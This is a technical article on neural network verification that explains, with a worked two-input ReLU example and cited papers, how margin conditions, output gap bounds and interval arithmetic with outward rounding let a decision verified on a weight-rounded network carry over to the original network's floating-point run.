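# Interval-arithmetic bounds for carrying a verified decision from a rounded neural network to the floating-point original

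## The rounded network, the original and the floating-point run

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, comes from aviation. Its network turns five measurements of a nearby aircraft, such as its distance and relative speed, into one of five advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one property its engineers specified, which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and getting closer. A solver, software that searches for a proof or a counterexample, has to determine whether this holds for every combination of measurements that fits the description.

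A solver can take very long to verify a network, so one may first simplify the network by rounding its weights to a coarse grid, such as the whole numbers. The solver's proof then applies to the rounded network, but the network that runs has the original weights and the small errors that floating-point arithmetic adds. Cordeiro and colleagues see two acceptable ways to resolve such mismatches. One can verify the program that actually runs, or show that guarantees about the verified network extend to it. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers, is a tool for the second approach.

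### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network the activation function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer usually omits the activation function. As long as the sum in each ReLU neuron keeps the same sign, the outputs are linear functions of the inputs, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

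A rule turns the network's numerical outputs into a decision. A classifier's decision is the class with the largest output, while other systems compare a single output with a threshold.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases:

- h1 = relu(1.02x1 − 0.97x2)
- h2 = relu(−1.01x1 + 0.98x2)
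- o1 = 0.99h1 + 0.03h2
- o2 = −0.02h1 + 1.01h2

This is the original network, f. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the hidden values are h1 = 0.331 and h2 = 0, and the outputs are o1 = 0.32769 and o2 = −0.00662, so the decision is class 1. The weights only approximately implement a rule that picks the larger of the two inputs.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding moves a weight to the nearest point of a grid. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the scheme that common machine-learning software uses. A real number r becomes the integer q = Round(r/s + z), which represents the value s(q − z). The scale s is the spacing of the grid, and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. If q falls outside the available range, the nearest available integer replaces it; otherwise the error is at most half the spacing. With a spacing of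 1/32, for example, the weight 0.97 becomes 31/32, or 0.96875.

With s = 1 and z = 0 the grid is the whole numbers, and the example turns into the rounded network, g:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x2 − x1)
- o1 = h1
- o2 = h2

The decision of g can be worked out without a solver. If x1 is larger, o1 is positive and o2 is zero, and the reverse holds if x2 is larger. The decision is therefore always the larger input, with a tie when the inputs are equal.

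Only the weights of g are rounded to a grid. Its hidden values can still be any real numbers, and g is still piecewise linear. Networks that engineers quantize for small devices usually also round the activations. In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, each layer computes its weighted sum, rounds the result to an integer, clips it to the available range (0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers) and only then applies the ReLU. The network then computes a step function instead of a piecewise-linear one. Many efficient verification methods for ReLU networks rely on linear programming, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) points out that these methods become extremely inefficient on step functions.

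### Why anyone verifies the rounded network

The example already shows one reason, which is that a person can read g. Solvers gain too. Huang and colleagues encode a quantized network as an integer linear program, a system of linear constraints over whole-number unknowns, and report that in their experience such programs are easier to solve than ones that mix integers with floating-point variables. (They and Henzinger's group study networks that run in quantized form, so in their setting the rounded network is the deployed one.)

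Simple weights also help with exhaustive checking. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from a task description, with no training, so the networks are not rounded copies of anything. Most of the weights are small integers or short binary fractions. The researchers found that the computation in a network that checks the digits of card numbers can reach only 145 distinct states, and they certified all 10^16 possible inputs in a tenth of a second. For a network that routes internet addresses, they covered all 2^32 addresses in 23 seconds by enumerating 2^20 patterns. These results show how little computation a proof can take when the weights are simple and the structure is orderly.

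Rounding does not always make verification easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the general problem stays hard for ReLU networks even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and they partly credit the layout of their networks for how little computation their own proofs needed. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the worst case gets harder still when the activations are rounded too. Whether it helps to verify g therefore depends on what rounding does to the particular network. The gain can be large if rounding removes most of the connections or, as here, exposes a simple rule, but there may be no gain if thousands of neurons still interact and the weights are only slightly simpler.

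### Floating-point numbers

Computers mostly represent real numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a floating-point number as one of the form M × 2^(e−p+1). The integer M is the significand, which holds the digits; e is the exponent, which sets the scale; and p is the precision, the number of binary digits available to M. The IEEE standard, which most processors follow, sets p at 11 for 16-bit numbers, 24 for 32-bit and 53 for 64-bit. The weight 1.02 cannot be written exactly in this form. The nearest 32-bit number is 8,556,380 × 2^−23, or about 1.01999998.

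The spacing between floating-point numbers grows with their size. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−23 apart, and the spacing doubles at each higher power of two. Relative to the size of the number, the spacing stays roughly constant, so error is usually measured in relative terms, using the unit roundoff u = 2^−p, which is about 6 × 10^−8 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0005 in 16-bit. *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) states that a single operation returns the exact result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size, as long as the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

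A neuron performs many such operations in a row, and their order can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 can be 0 or 1. The spacing between available numbers just above 2^24 is 2, so 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard tie rule rounds it down to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. If the two large terms cancel first, the sum is 1. Order can also affect sums of everyday numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.

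Hardware that adds many terms in parallel may add them in a different order on different machines or in different runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore treats the output of a deployed network as a set of possible values that depends on the input, the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations.

### Three objects and two gaps

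A proof that starts from g and ends at a running machine has to keep three things apart:

- the rounded network g, which the solver has verified;
- the exact evaluation of the original, f(x), which is the output f would give if the computer carried out every sum and product without rounding;
- the floating-point run of the original, written f̂(x), which is what the hardware produces.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call an evaluation "exact" when it uses the weights as the computer stores them and does no rounding. The exact evaluation of a network with a 32-bit weight of 1.02 therefore uses 1.01999998, and the difference from 1.02 does not count as an arithmetic error. The hand calculations for the example use the two-digit decimals in place of the stored weights. The two differ by at most 6 × 10^−8 per weight, which is too small to affect any digit shown.

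Two gaps separate the three objects. The weight gap, between g(x) and f(x), exists because the two networks have different weights, and it would remain on a perfect computer. The arithmetic gap, between f(x) and f̂(x), exists because hardware rounds, and it would remain if nobody had ever simplified the network. Suppose, to make the arithmetic gap visible, that a machine kept only three significant decimal digits. For the input (0.8, 0.5) the example gives:

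| | o1 | o2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded network g | 0.3 | 0 | class 1 |
| Exact evaluation of f | 0.32769 | −0.00662 | class 1 |
| Three-digit run of f | 0.328 | −0.00662 | class 1 |

For o1 the weight gap is 0.02769 and the arithmetic gap is 0.00031. The total distance between the run and the rounded network is 0.028, which here is exactly their sum. In general it can be smaller, because the two errors may partly cancel, but it can never be larger. For each output i,

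|f̂ᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ |f̂ᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| + |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)|.

This is the triangle inequality, and it allows the two gaps to be bounded by separate methods. Suppose the weight gap is proved to be at most W, and the arithmetic gap at most A, for every output and every input in a region. Then τ = W + A is an output gap bound, meaning that every output of the run is within τ of the matching output of g throughout the region. If τ is small enough compared with the lead of g's winning output, the run must make the same decision as g. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of closeness between two networks ε-equivalence and list it as a property to verify.

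Neither gap is safe to ignore. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust, meaning that small input changes would not alter its decision. They searched systematically for inputs that broke this claim through arithmetic error alone. In the example, the weight gap changes the decision. For the input (0.50, 0.51), g gives o1 = 0 and o2 = 0.01 and correctly picks class 2, but the exact evaluation of f gives o1 = 0.0151 and o2 = −0.0003, so f picks class 1.

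### Why samples cannot close the gaps

Running both networks on many inputs and recording the largest difference gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, but a proof needs an upper bound. In the example, f and g disagree whenever x2 exceeds x1 by less than about 4.1%. These points make up just under 2% of the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a sample of 100 random points misses them all about one time in seven. When a network has hundreds of inputs instead of two, the region of disagreement can be a far smaller fraction of the input space.

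Large samples also miss faults in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights in their networks and compared random testing with proof. Random tests, each on 20,000 inputs, missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong. Their shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but it is wrong for every distance above 4,096.

Trying every input is possible in principle, because a computer can represent only finitely many, but it quickly becomes impractical. Two 32-bit floating-point inputs that each run from 1 to 2 already give 2^46 pairs, about 70 trillion, and every further input multiplies the count by about eight million.

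The arithmetic gap poses a separate difficulty because, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, rounding can move the output of the floating-point run by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. A limit on how fast the outputs change therefore supports conclusions about the points between two samples for the exact evaluation, but not for the run. Murray's experiments also show that a search can miss errors that exist. He examined three image classifiers with robustness certificates from a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. A search close to the decision boundary found false certificates for all three models, at perturbations between roughly 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A later attack on certified test images, at the usual sizes of perturbation, found no image that the 32-bit run classified differently. Errors as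 small as those from the first search hardly matter for recognising images, but the attack on the test images could not have shown that they were small.

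## When a bound on the outputs guarantees the same decision

How small an output gap bound τ has to be depends on how far the winning output of g leads the others.

Let c be the class that g picks for an input x, and let j be any other class. Going from g to the run can lower output c by at most τ and raise output j by at most τ. Therefore

f̂_c(x) − f̂_j(x) ≥ (g_c(x) − τ) − (g_j(x) + τ) = g_c(x) − g_j(x) − 2τ.

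If the margin of g at x exceeds 2τ, the right-hand side is positive for every rival j, and the run also picks c. Comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so choosing the largest output adds no further error.

In the two-input example, take the box with x1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, where g gives o1 = x1 − x2 and o2 = 0. Its smallest margin is 0.3, at (0.6, 0.3), so any τ below 0.15 guarantees that the run picks class 1 throughout the box. The weight gap is at most 0.0198 by hand calculation. The arithmetic error would have to exceed 0.13 to break the guarantee, and the error from 32-bit arithmetic on a network this small is far below that.

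The factor of 2 cannot be reduced if τ is all we know about the gap. If g outputs 0.3 and 0 and τ is 0.15, the run could tie at 0.15 for both classes.

### Sharper versions of the rule

A single τ has to cover the largest change in any output, in either direction, so a more detailed analysis can require a smaller lead. The last column of the table gives the lead that each kind of bound requires on the box above, counting only the weight gap. On that box, replacing g by f raises o1 by 0.00985 to 0.01975 and lowers o2 by 0.00642 to 0.01438.

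| Proved bound | Lead g must have over class j | On the example box |
|---|---|---|
| Every output moves by at most τ | more than 2τ | 0.0395 |
| Output i moves by at most τᵢ | more than τ_c + τ_j | 0.0341 |
| Output i changes by between lᵢ and uᵢ | more than u_j − l_c | −0.0163 |
| The lead of c over j shrinks by at most d | more than d | −0.0202 |

The negative entries mean that the change of weights can only widen the lead of class 1 on this box, so class 1 wins in f wherever it leads or ties in g. Bounding the lead itself gives the sharpest condition, because errors that push both outputs in the same direction cancel in the difference. If rounding raised every output by 5, τ would be at least 5, but no decision would change.

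A decision that compares one output with a threshold needs a margin of only τ, since only one number can change. If g(x) is more than τ above the threshold, the run's output is also above it, and the same holds below. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this version for the arithmetic gap alone: when the exact output clears the threshold by more than their error bound, the 32-bit run makes the same decision regardless of the order in which the hardware adds the terms. They applied it to a network that reads Roman numerals and has some weights, such as 0.01, that binary fractions cannot represent exactly. Over all numerals from 1 to 3,999, the margin was 57 times the error bound.

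### The solver has to prove a margin

A solver usually receives the property "output c is the largest". A proof shows that the margin of g is positive, but not how large it is. In the box with x1 between 0.49 and 0.50 and x2 between 0.51 and 0.52, x2 is always the larger input, so a solver can correctly prove that g picks class 2 throughout. But the box includes the earlier input (0.50, 0.51), where f picks class 1, so the same claim about f is false.

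This failure occurs because g leads by only 0.01 at (0.50, 0.51), not because the weight gap is large. The gap is 0.0151 there and nearly twice as large at (0.8, 0.5), where the two networks still agree because g leads by 0.3.

The remedy is to strengthen the property from "output c is the largest" to "output c exceeds every other output by more than 2τ". The solver then searches for a violation, which is an input x in the region and another output j for which g_c(x) ≤ g_j(x) + 2τ. If it proves that no violation exists, the decision carries over to the original network. The new query differs from the old one only in a constant and remains linear in the outputs. Alternatively, the solver can compute the smallest margin in the region, to be compared with 2τ afterwards. This avoids a new query each time the bound improves.

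Some tools accept limits on single outputs but not on differences between outputs, so they need a small adaptation. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, met this limitation in α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. They appended a layer that computes the required combinations of outputs, so that each condition became a limit on a single output of the enlarged network.

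Properties that forbid a decision require a slightly different strengthening. Under the collision-avoidance rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict", any of the other four advisories may win. It is enough that at every input in the region, some other advisory beats "clear of conflict" by more than 2τ. This can be a different advisory at different inputs.

An input that violates the strengthened property may not be a fault in the original network. On the small box above, any valid τ is at least 0.0151, so g must lead by more than 0.03. The input (0.50, 0.51) violates this condition, and f and g disagree there. The input (0.49, 0.515) also violates it, because g leads by only 0.025, but f gives about 0.0005 and 0.0099 and agrees with g. Running the original on the solver's counterexample shows whether the two networks disagree at that input, but not whether they disagree at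 its neighbours.

### Bounding the original directly

Interval arithmetic can also bypass g. Suppose an interval pass through the original network, with allowance for arithmetic error, gives output c a lower limit above the upper limit of every other output. Then the floating-point run picks c everywhere in the region. This check needs no rounded network and no margin from one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, also compare separate output bounds, subtracting the rival's upper limit from the winner's lower limit to bound the margin.

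For a network as small as the example, the direct route is simpler, but it works only if the output intervals do not overlap. On a wide region the outputs vary a great deal, and the intervals must cover that variation plus any overestimate from interval arithmetic. With the transfer rule, the solver handles the variation on the simpler network g, and interval arithmetic only has to bound how much the outputs of f and g differ on the same input. The extra steps are therefore useful when a solver can verify the decision of g on a region where the intervals for f overlap.

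Another option is to give a solver both networks and check whether any input makes them decide differently. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, encoded the problem this way for SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The method needs no margin, but they report that it did not scale to networks of the size commonly used to recognise handwritten digits. It also requires the solver to handle the original network, which rounding was meant to avoid.

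### Equivalent outputs and equivalent decisions

Top-1 equivalence is the counterpart of ε-equivalence for decisions. Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region if they assign the same class to every input in it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this argmax equivalence and break ties in favor of the output with the lower index.

Two networks are ε-equivalent if the distance between their outputs stays below ε. If that distance is the largest gap between corresponding outputs, ε plays the role of τ, and the decisions agree wherever the margin is at least 2ε. If it is the sum of the gaps, a margin of ε is enough, because the gaps for the chosen output and any other output cannot add up to more than that sum.

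Neither property implies the other. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each component but give different classes. Multiplying every output of a network by 1,000 changes no decision but can move the outputs far from their original values. Teuber, Kern and colleagues also found pairs of networks in their benchmarks for which one property held and the other did not.

If g agrees with f on every decision in a region, and f agrees with f̂ there, then g also agrees with f̂. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalence is not transitive in this way, because the distances can add up. Transferring the decision in two steps, first across the weight gap W and then across the arithmetic gap A, does not reduce the margin g needs. The step from f to f̂ requires f to have a margin above 2A, and we know only that f's margin is at least g's margin minus 2W, so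 g still needs a margin above 2(W + A).

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) showed that proving ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The 2024 work proved the same for top-1 equivalence. Interval methods trade completeness for speed, so they sometimes fail to prove a bound that is true.

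Top-1 equivalence is also hard to prove over a large connected region where g makes more than one decision. The outputs of g change continuously, so its margin falls to zero somewhere on any path between two inputs with different decisions. The 2τ rule therefore leaves a strip undecided along the boundary. In the example, the weight gap reaches 0.0495 over the whole square with inputs between 0 and 1, so the strip contains every point where the inputs differ by 0.099 or less. The strip covers about 19% of the square, although f and g disagree on less than 2% of the square. Using smaller regions, each with its own smaller τ, would shrink the strip but cannot remove it.

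Teuber, Kern and colleagues had the same problem when they compared trained networks with copies pruned by deleting neurons. Bounding the difference between the two networks helped them prove ε-equivalence but slowed down proofs of top-1 equivalence. They say this is because top-1 equivalence covers inputs where the reference network's top class barely outscores the next, and a difference bound that allows any movement against the top class is useless there.

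They therefore restricted the claim to inputs on which the reference network is confident. Many classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. If the winning class has probability at least δ, where δ is at least one half, its output exceeds every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At 90% confidence this lead is at least about 2.2, so any τ below 1.09 guarantees the same decision. At 99% confidence the lead is at least about 4.6.

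On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, their tool proved this restricted equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. The thresholds were sometimes too high to be of much use. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 99.99999%, which corresponds to a lead of about 16. These experiments used the original network as the trusted reference and the pruned copy as the network to be deployed. If the verified reference were a rounded network, the same calculation would use the confidence of g.

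### Transfer from pruned and abstract networks

Li and colleagues state the transfer rule in the direction needed here, from a simplified network to the original. They verify networks on Ising machines, hardware that searches over a limited number of binary variables, and they prune the networks to reduce the number of variables needed. They take a ball of permitted perturbations around an input whose correct class is known, and assume a bound τ on the gap between the original and pruned networks throughout the ball. The quantity of interest is the worst-case margin, the smallest lead of the correct class anywhere in the ball, which is negative if another class scores higher at some point.

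Their theorem follows from the fact that moving every output by at most τ changes the margin by at most 2τ. If L and U are proved lower and upper bounds on the worst-case margin of the pruned network, the worst-case margin of the original lies between L − 2τ and U + 2τ. Three outcomes are possible:

- If L > 2τ, the original keeps the correct class throughout the ball.
- If U ≤ −2τ, the original is not robust, because at some input a rival at least ties with the correct class.
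- Otherwise the result for the pruned network does not settle the matter.

Refutation can be useful when the simplified network has a clear fault. Suppose the specification for the first example box had required class 2. The worst-case margin of g for class 2 is −0.7, at (0.8, 0.1), so the original would also violate the specification for any τ up to 0.35. Li and colleagues define τ for the weight gap, but the same inequalities cover the floating-point run if τ also includes the arithmetic gap.

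The logic does not depend on pruning or rounding. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues give a general proof rule for networks that a verifier has simplified. The rule establishes a property of the original network by combining a proof that the simplified, or abstract, network satisfies the property with a proof that the abstraction is valid, meaning that if the abstract network satisfies the property, the original must too. Separate tools can produce the two proofs, and an independent program can check them, so the result need not depend on trusting a verifier that may contain bugs. Elboher and colleagues present the framework as preliminary and leave its evaluation to later work.

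One way to abstract a neural network is to merge neurons that have similar ranges. The biases of the next layer become intervals to account for the resulting error, so the abstract network returns a set of possible outputs that contains the original's output. The 2τ rule fits the same pattern. Adding the interval from −τ to τ to each output of g gives an abstract network whose output set contains f̂(x) for every x in the region. Requiring c to win for every choice of values in those intervals is the same as requiring c to lead by more than 2τ in g. The bound τ therefore shows that the abstraction is valid, and the solver's result about the margin shows that c wins in the abstract network.

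### Which properties carry over

If the margin condition holds throughout a region, g and the run make the same decision on every input there, so any property that depends only on those decisions holds for both or for neither. Such properties include robustness, never issuing a forbidden advisory, and giving two related inputs the same class, provided both lie in the region. If g picks the wrong class for an input in the region, the run picks the same wrong class.

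The ranking of the other classes may still change. To preserve the order of the k largest outputs, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues call top-k equivalence, each of them must exceed the next by more than 2τ. If each output can move by τ, the ratio between the softmax probabilities of two classes can also change by a factor of up to e^(2τ), or about 1.35 for τ = 0.15. A requirement such as "at least 90% confident" therefore needs its own allowance for error.

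The guarantee covers only inputs inside the region, and a network's output does not show whether its input was outside. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that their certified calendar network returns a weekday for a date that does not exist, and that their certified income-tax network, which covers incomes up to $2 million, mishandles filing status above about $3.03 million. They recommend a quick check on the input before the network runs, such as validating the date or flagging an income above the limit. If the region is a box, the check compares each coordinate of the input with its lower and upper limits.

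## Passing intervals through a network

The direct check on the original network and the gap bound τ both need limits that hold for every input in a region. Interval arithmetic supplies these limits. It began as a way to bound errors in numerical computation, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Outside verification, *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies it to networks that stand in for models of physical systems, to find how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result.

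### Rules for calculating with intervals

An interval [l, u] contains every number from l to u. Each arithmetic operation has a rule that returns an interval for the result:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| [l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] |
| [l₁, u₁] − [l₂, u₂] | [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂] |
| k × [l, u] | [kl, ku] if k ≥ 0, otherwise [ku, kl] |
| [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] | from the smallest to the largest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂ |
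| t([l, u]), where t is an increasing function | [t(l), t(u)] |

An interval pass applies these rules in place of the ordinary operations. Its central property is containment, which means that if the starting intervals contain the inputs, every later interval contains the number that exact evaluation gives at the same step.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the calculation. The starting intervals contain the inputs by assumption, and a constant k becomes the interval [k, k]. Suppose a step combines two earlier numbers, p and q, that lie in their intervals. The rule for that operation returns an interval that contains the result for every pair of numbers drawn from the two intervals, including p and q. The argument works for any input in the region, so a single pass covers them all.

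Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) state this property in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* for any network built from constants, inputs, sums, multiples and activation functions. One of their examples is a single neuron that computes σ(x1 + 0.5x2), where σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. If x1 runs from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0.6 to 1, the sum lies in [0.3, 1.5] and the output in [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], or about [0.57, 0.82].

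The output interval contains every value the output can take, but it may also contain values that no input produces. An interval pass can therefore prove that one class always has the highest score, but overlapping output intervals do not prove that another class ever scores higher.

### From one layer to the whole example

A layer first computes z = Wx + b, where W is its matrix of weights and b its list of biases. To find the lower limit of each entry of z, we multiply each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then add the products and the bias. For the upper limit, we swap the lower and upper input limits.

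*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent form that takes less computation. It describes each interval by its centre c and its radius r, which is half the interval's width. The new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The new radius is |W|r because moving input j by at most rⱼ changes the product wᵢⱼxⱼ by at most |wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case all these changes push the sum the same way. This form takes two matrix products per layer instead of four, so a whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

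For the activation function, it is easier to go back to the endpoints. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the sigmoid and other increasing functions work the same way.

The example box, with x1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, has centre (0.7, 0.2) and radius 0.1 in both directions. The pass through the original network f gives:

- The sum in the first hidden neuron has centre 1.02 × 0.7 − 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.520 and radius (1.02 + 0.97) × 0.1 = 0.199, so it lies in [0.321, 0.719]. ReLU leaves this interval unchanged.
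- The sum in the second hidden neuron has centre −0.511 and radius 0.199, so it lies in [−0.710, −0.312]. ReLU turns it into 0 throughout the box.
- The output o1 is 0.99h1 and lies in [0.31779, 0.71181].
- The output o2 is −0.02h1 and lies in [−0.01438, −0.00642].

The lower limit of o1 exceeds the upper limit of o2, so in exact arithmetic f picks class 1 everywhere in the box.

As with the gap bounds, bounding the lead directly can give a tighter result than comparing separate output intervals. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the comparison into the last layer. In the example, the lead of class 1 is o1 − o2 = 1.01h1 − 0.98h2, which is at least 1.01 × 0.321 = 0.32421. The separate intervals give the same figure here because both outputs take their worst-case values when h1 is 0.321.

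Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention scores by multiplying two lists of numbers that both come from the input, then use the scores to weight a third list. Both factors in these products depend on the input, so a pass uses the four-product rule from the table. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], the endpoint products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. Attention also divides exponentials by their sum, which is possible because the interval for that sum never includes zero.

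### Outward rounding

The containment proof assumes that the verifier computes the endpoints exactly, but the verifier also runs on floating-point hardware. If it keeps only three significant digits, like the machine in the earlier example, it rounds the lower endpoint of o1, 0.99 × 0.321 = 0.31779, to the nearest three-digit number, 0.318. The interval then leaves out 0.31779, which f outputs at the corner (0.6, 0.3).

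Outward rounding prevents this. The verifier rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the interval for o1 becomes [0.317, 0.712]. It treats constants the same way. Tsao and Talbot (2026) explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that a number such as 0.1, which has no exact binary form, becomes an interval between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Every rounding step widens the interval slightly but keeps every possible value inside it.

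PyRAT is a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has been developing since 2019. Its sound mode chooses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation, according to Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. The mode works only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. On GPUs, PyRAT relies on the PyTorch library, which cannot change the direction of rounding, so soundness is not guaranteed.

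Tsao and Talbot compared the two versions on nine problems from a verification competition, with a limit of five minutes each. The version with outward rounding finished only one, which they attribute to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode. The faster graphics-processor version wrongly declared networks safe on two problems that had counterexamples. These errors are weak evidence about the effect of rounding, because the version with outward rounding ran out of time on both problems and gave no answer to compare.

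Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the exact evaluation f(x), which may differ from the floating-point result f̂(x). In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) define a pass whose intervals contain f̂(x) instead. They round the endpoints to the nearest floating-point number, as the hardware does, and add the terms of each sum in a fixed order. Rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two results, so the rounded endpoints still enclose the rounded value of every number between the original endpoints. Rounding outward in the same number format and order would enclose both f̂(x) and f(x). Both guarantees for f̂(x) hold only if the deployed machine adds the terms in the order the pass assumed.

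### Intervals for the weights

We can also replace each weight of the rounded network g with an interval that contains both that weight and the matching weight of f. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) calls the result an interval neural network. Its possible outputs are those produced by any choice of weights within the intervals. One pass therefore covers f, g and every other network whose weights lie within the intervals, so a retrained network needs no new proof if its weights stay within them.

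In the example, no weight of f differs from its rounded value by more than 0.03. The weight 1 becomes [0.97, 1.03], −1 becomes [−1.03, −0.97] and 0 becomes [−0.03, 0.03]. On the same box, h1 lies in [0.273, 0.727] and h2 is still 0. The output o1 is then at least 0.97 × 0.273 = 0.26481 and o2 is at most 0.03 × 0.727 = 0.02181, so every network with weights in these intervals assigns the whole box to class 1.

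Without the original weights, we know only that each one was rounded to the nearest whole number, so the intervals have to extend 0.5 in each direction from the rounded weights. h1 then lies in [0, 1.15] and h2 in [0, 0.15], which gives [−0.075, 1.8] for o1 and [−0.575, 0.8] for o2. These output intervals overlap, so the proof fails.

A sharper method would also fail, because some networks in the ±0.5 range pick class 2 in this box. For example, if the first hidden neuron has weights 0.5 and −1.5 and the second has −0.5 and 1.5, the hidden values at (0.6, 0.3) are 0 and 0.15. With the output weights of g, the outputs are also 0 and 0.15. The decision of g does not carry over to every network that rounds to g, so a proof has to use more information about the original weights.

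Between these two cases, whether we can prove the decision depends on how we compare the outputs. If we compute a separate interval for each output, we can prove it for weight changes up to about 0.157. If we merge the comparison into the last layer, we can prove it for any change below one third, because the lead of class 1 is then a positive multiple of h1. Above one third, some network in the range outputs class 2.

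Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal introduced interval weights to shrink networks by merging neurons. In their construction, an interval can contain all the original weights and still be wrong. Suppose we merge two neurons in one layer and two in the next, and the four connections between them have weights 7, 8, 10 and 11. The interval [7, 11] contains all four weights, but the merged neuron in the first layer replaces two neurons, so both endpoints must be doubled to give [14, 22]. In a smaller example from their paper, leaving out this factor gives an output of 1 when the original network outputs 2.

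### Why intervals are loose

An interval records the lowest and highest values of a quantity but not how the quantity depends on the inputs. If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0, because the rule allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. Similarly, if x lies in [−1, 1], the product rule gives [−1, 1] for x × x, although x × x is never negative.

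Networks combine related quantities in almost every layer. In the example, the sums in the two hidden neurons before ReLU, z1 and z2, add up to 0.01x1 + 0.01x2, which lies in [0.007, 0.011] on the box. Adding their intervals instead gives [−0.389, 0.407], which is about 200 times as wide. Each interval is as narrow as it can be, so all of the excess width comes from treating z1 and z2 as independent.

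*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) shows where interval bounds become wider than necessary in a network with several layers of weights but no activation functions. The narrowest output box has radius |W_L ⋯ W_1|r, found by multiplying the weight matrices and then taking the absolute value of each entry. A layer-by-layer pass takes the absolute values first, giving |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|r, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. For the sum z1 + z2, the narrowest radius is 0.002, while the layer-by-layer radius is 0.398. According to the survey, intervals also tend to widen as a network gets deeper.

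The looseness of the intervals depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network's interval pass comes arbitrarily close to the function's true range. Hwang and colleagues proved a version for floating-point networks in which the interval limits exactly match the range of the rounded function. These theorems establish that suitable networks exist, but Wang and colleagues also showed that, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no efficient method can construct them in general.

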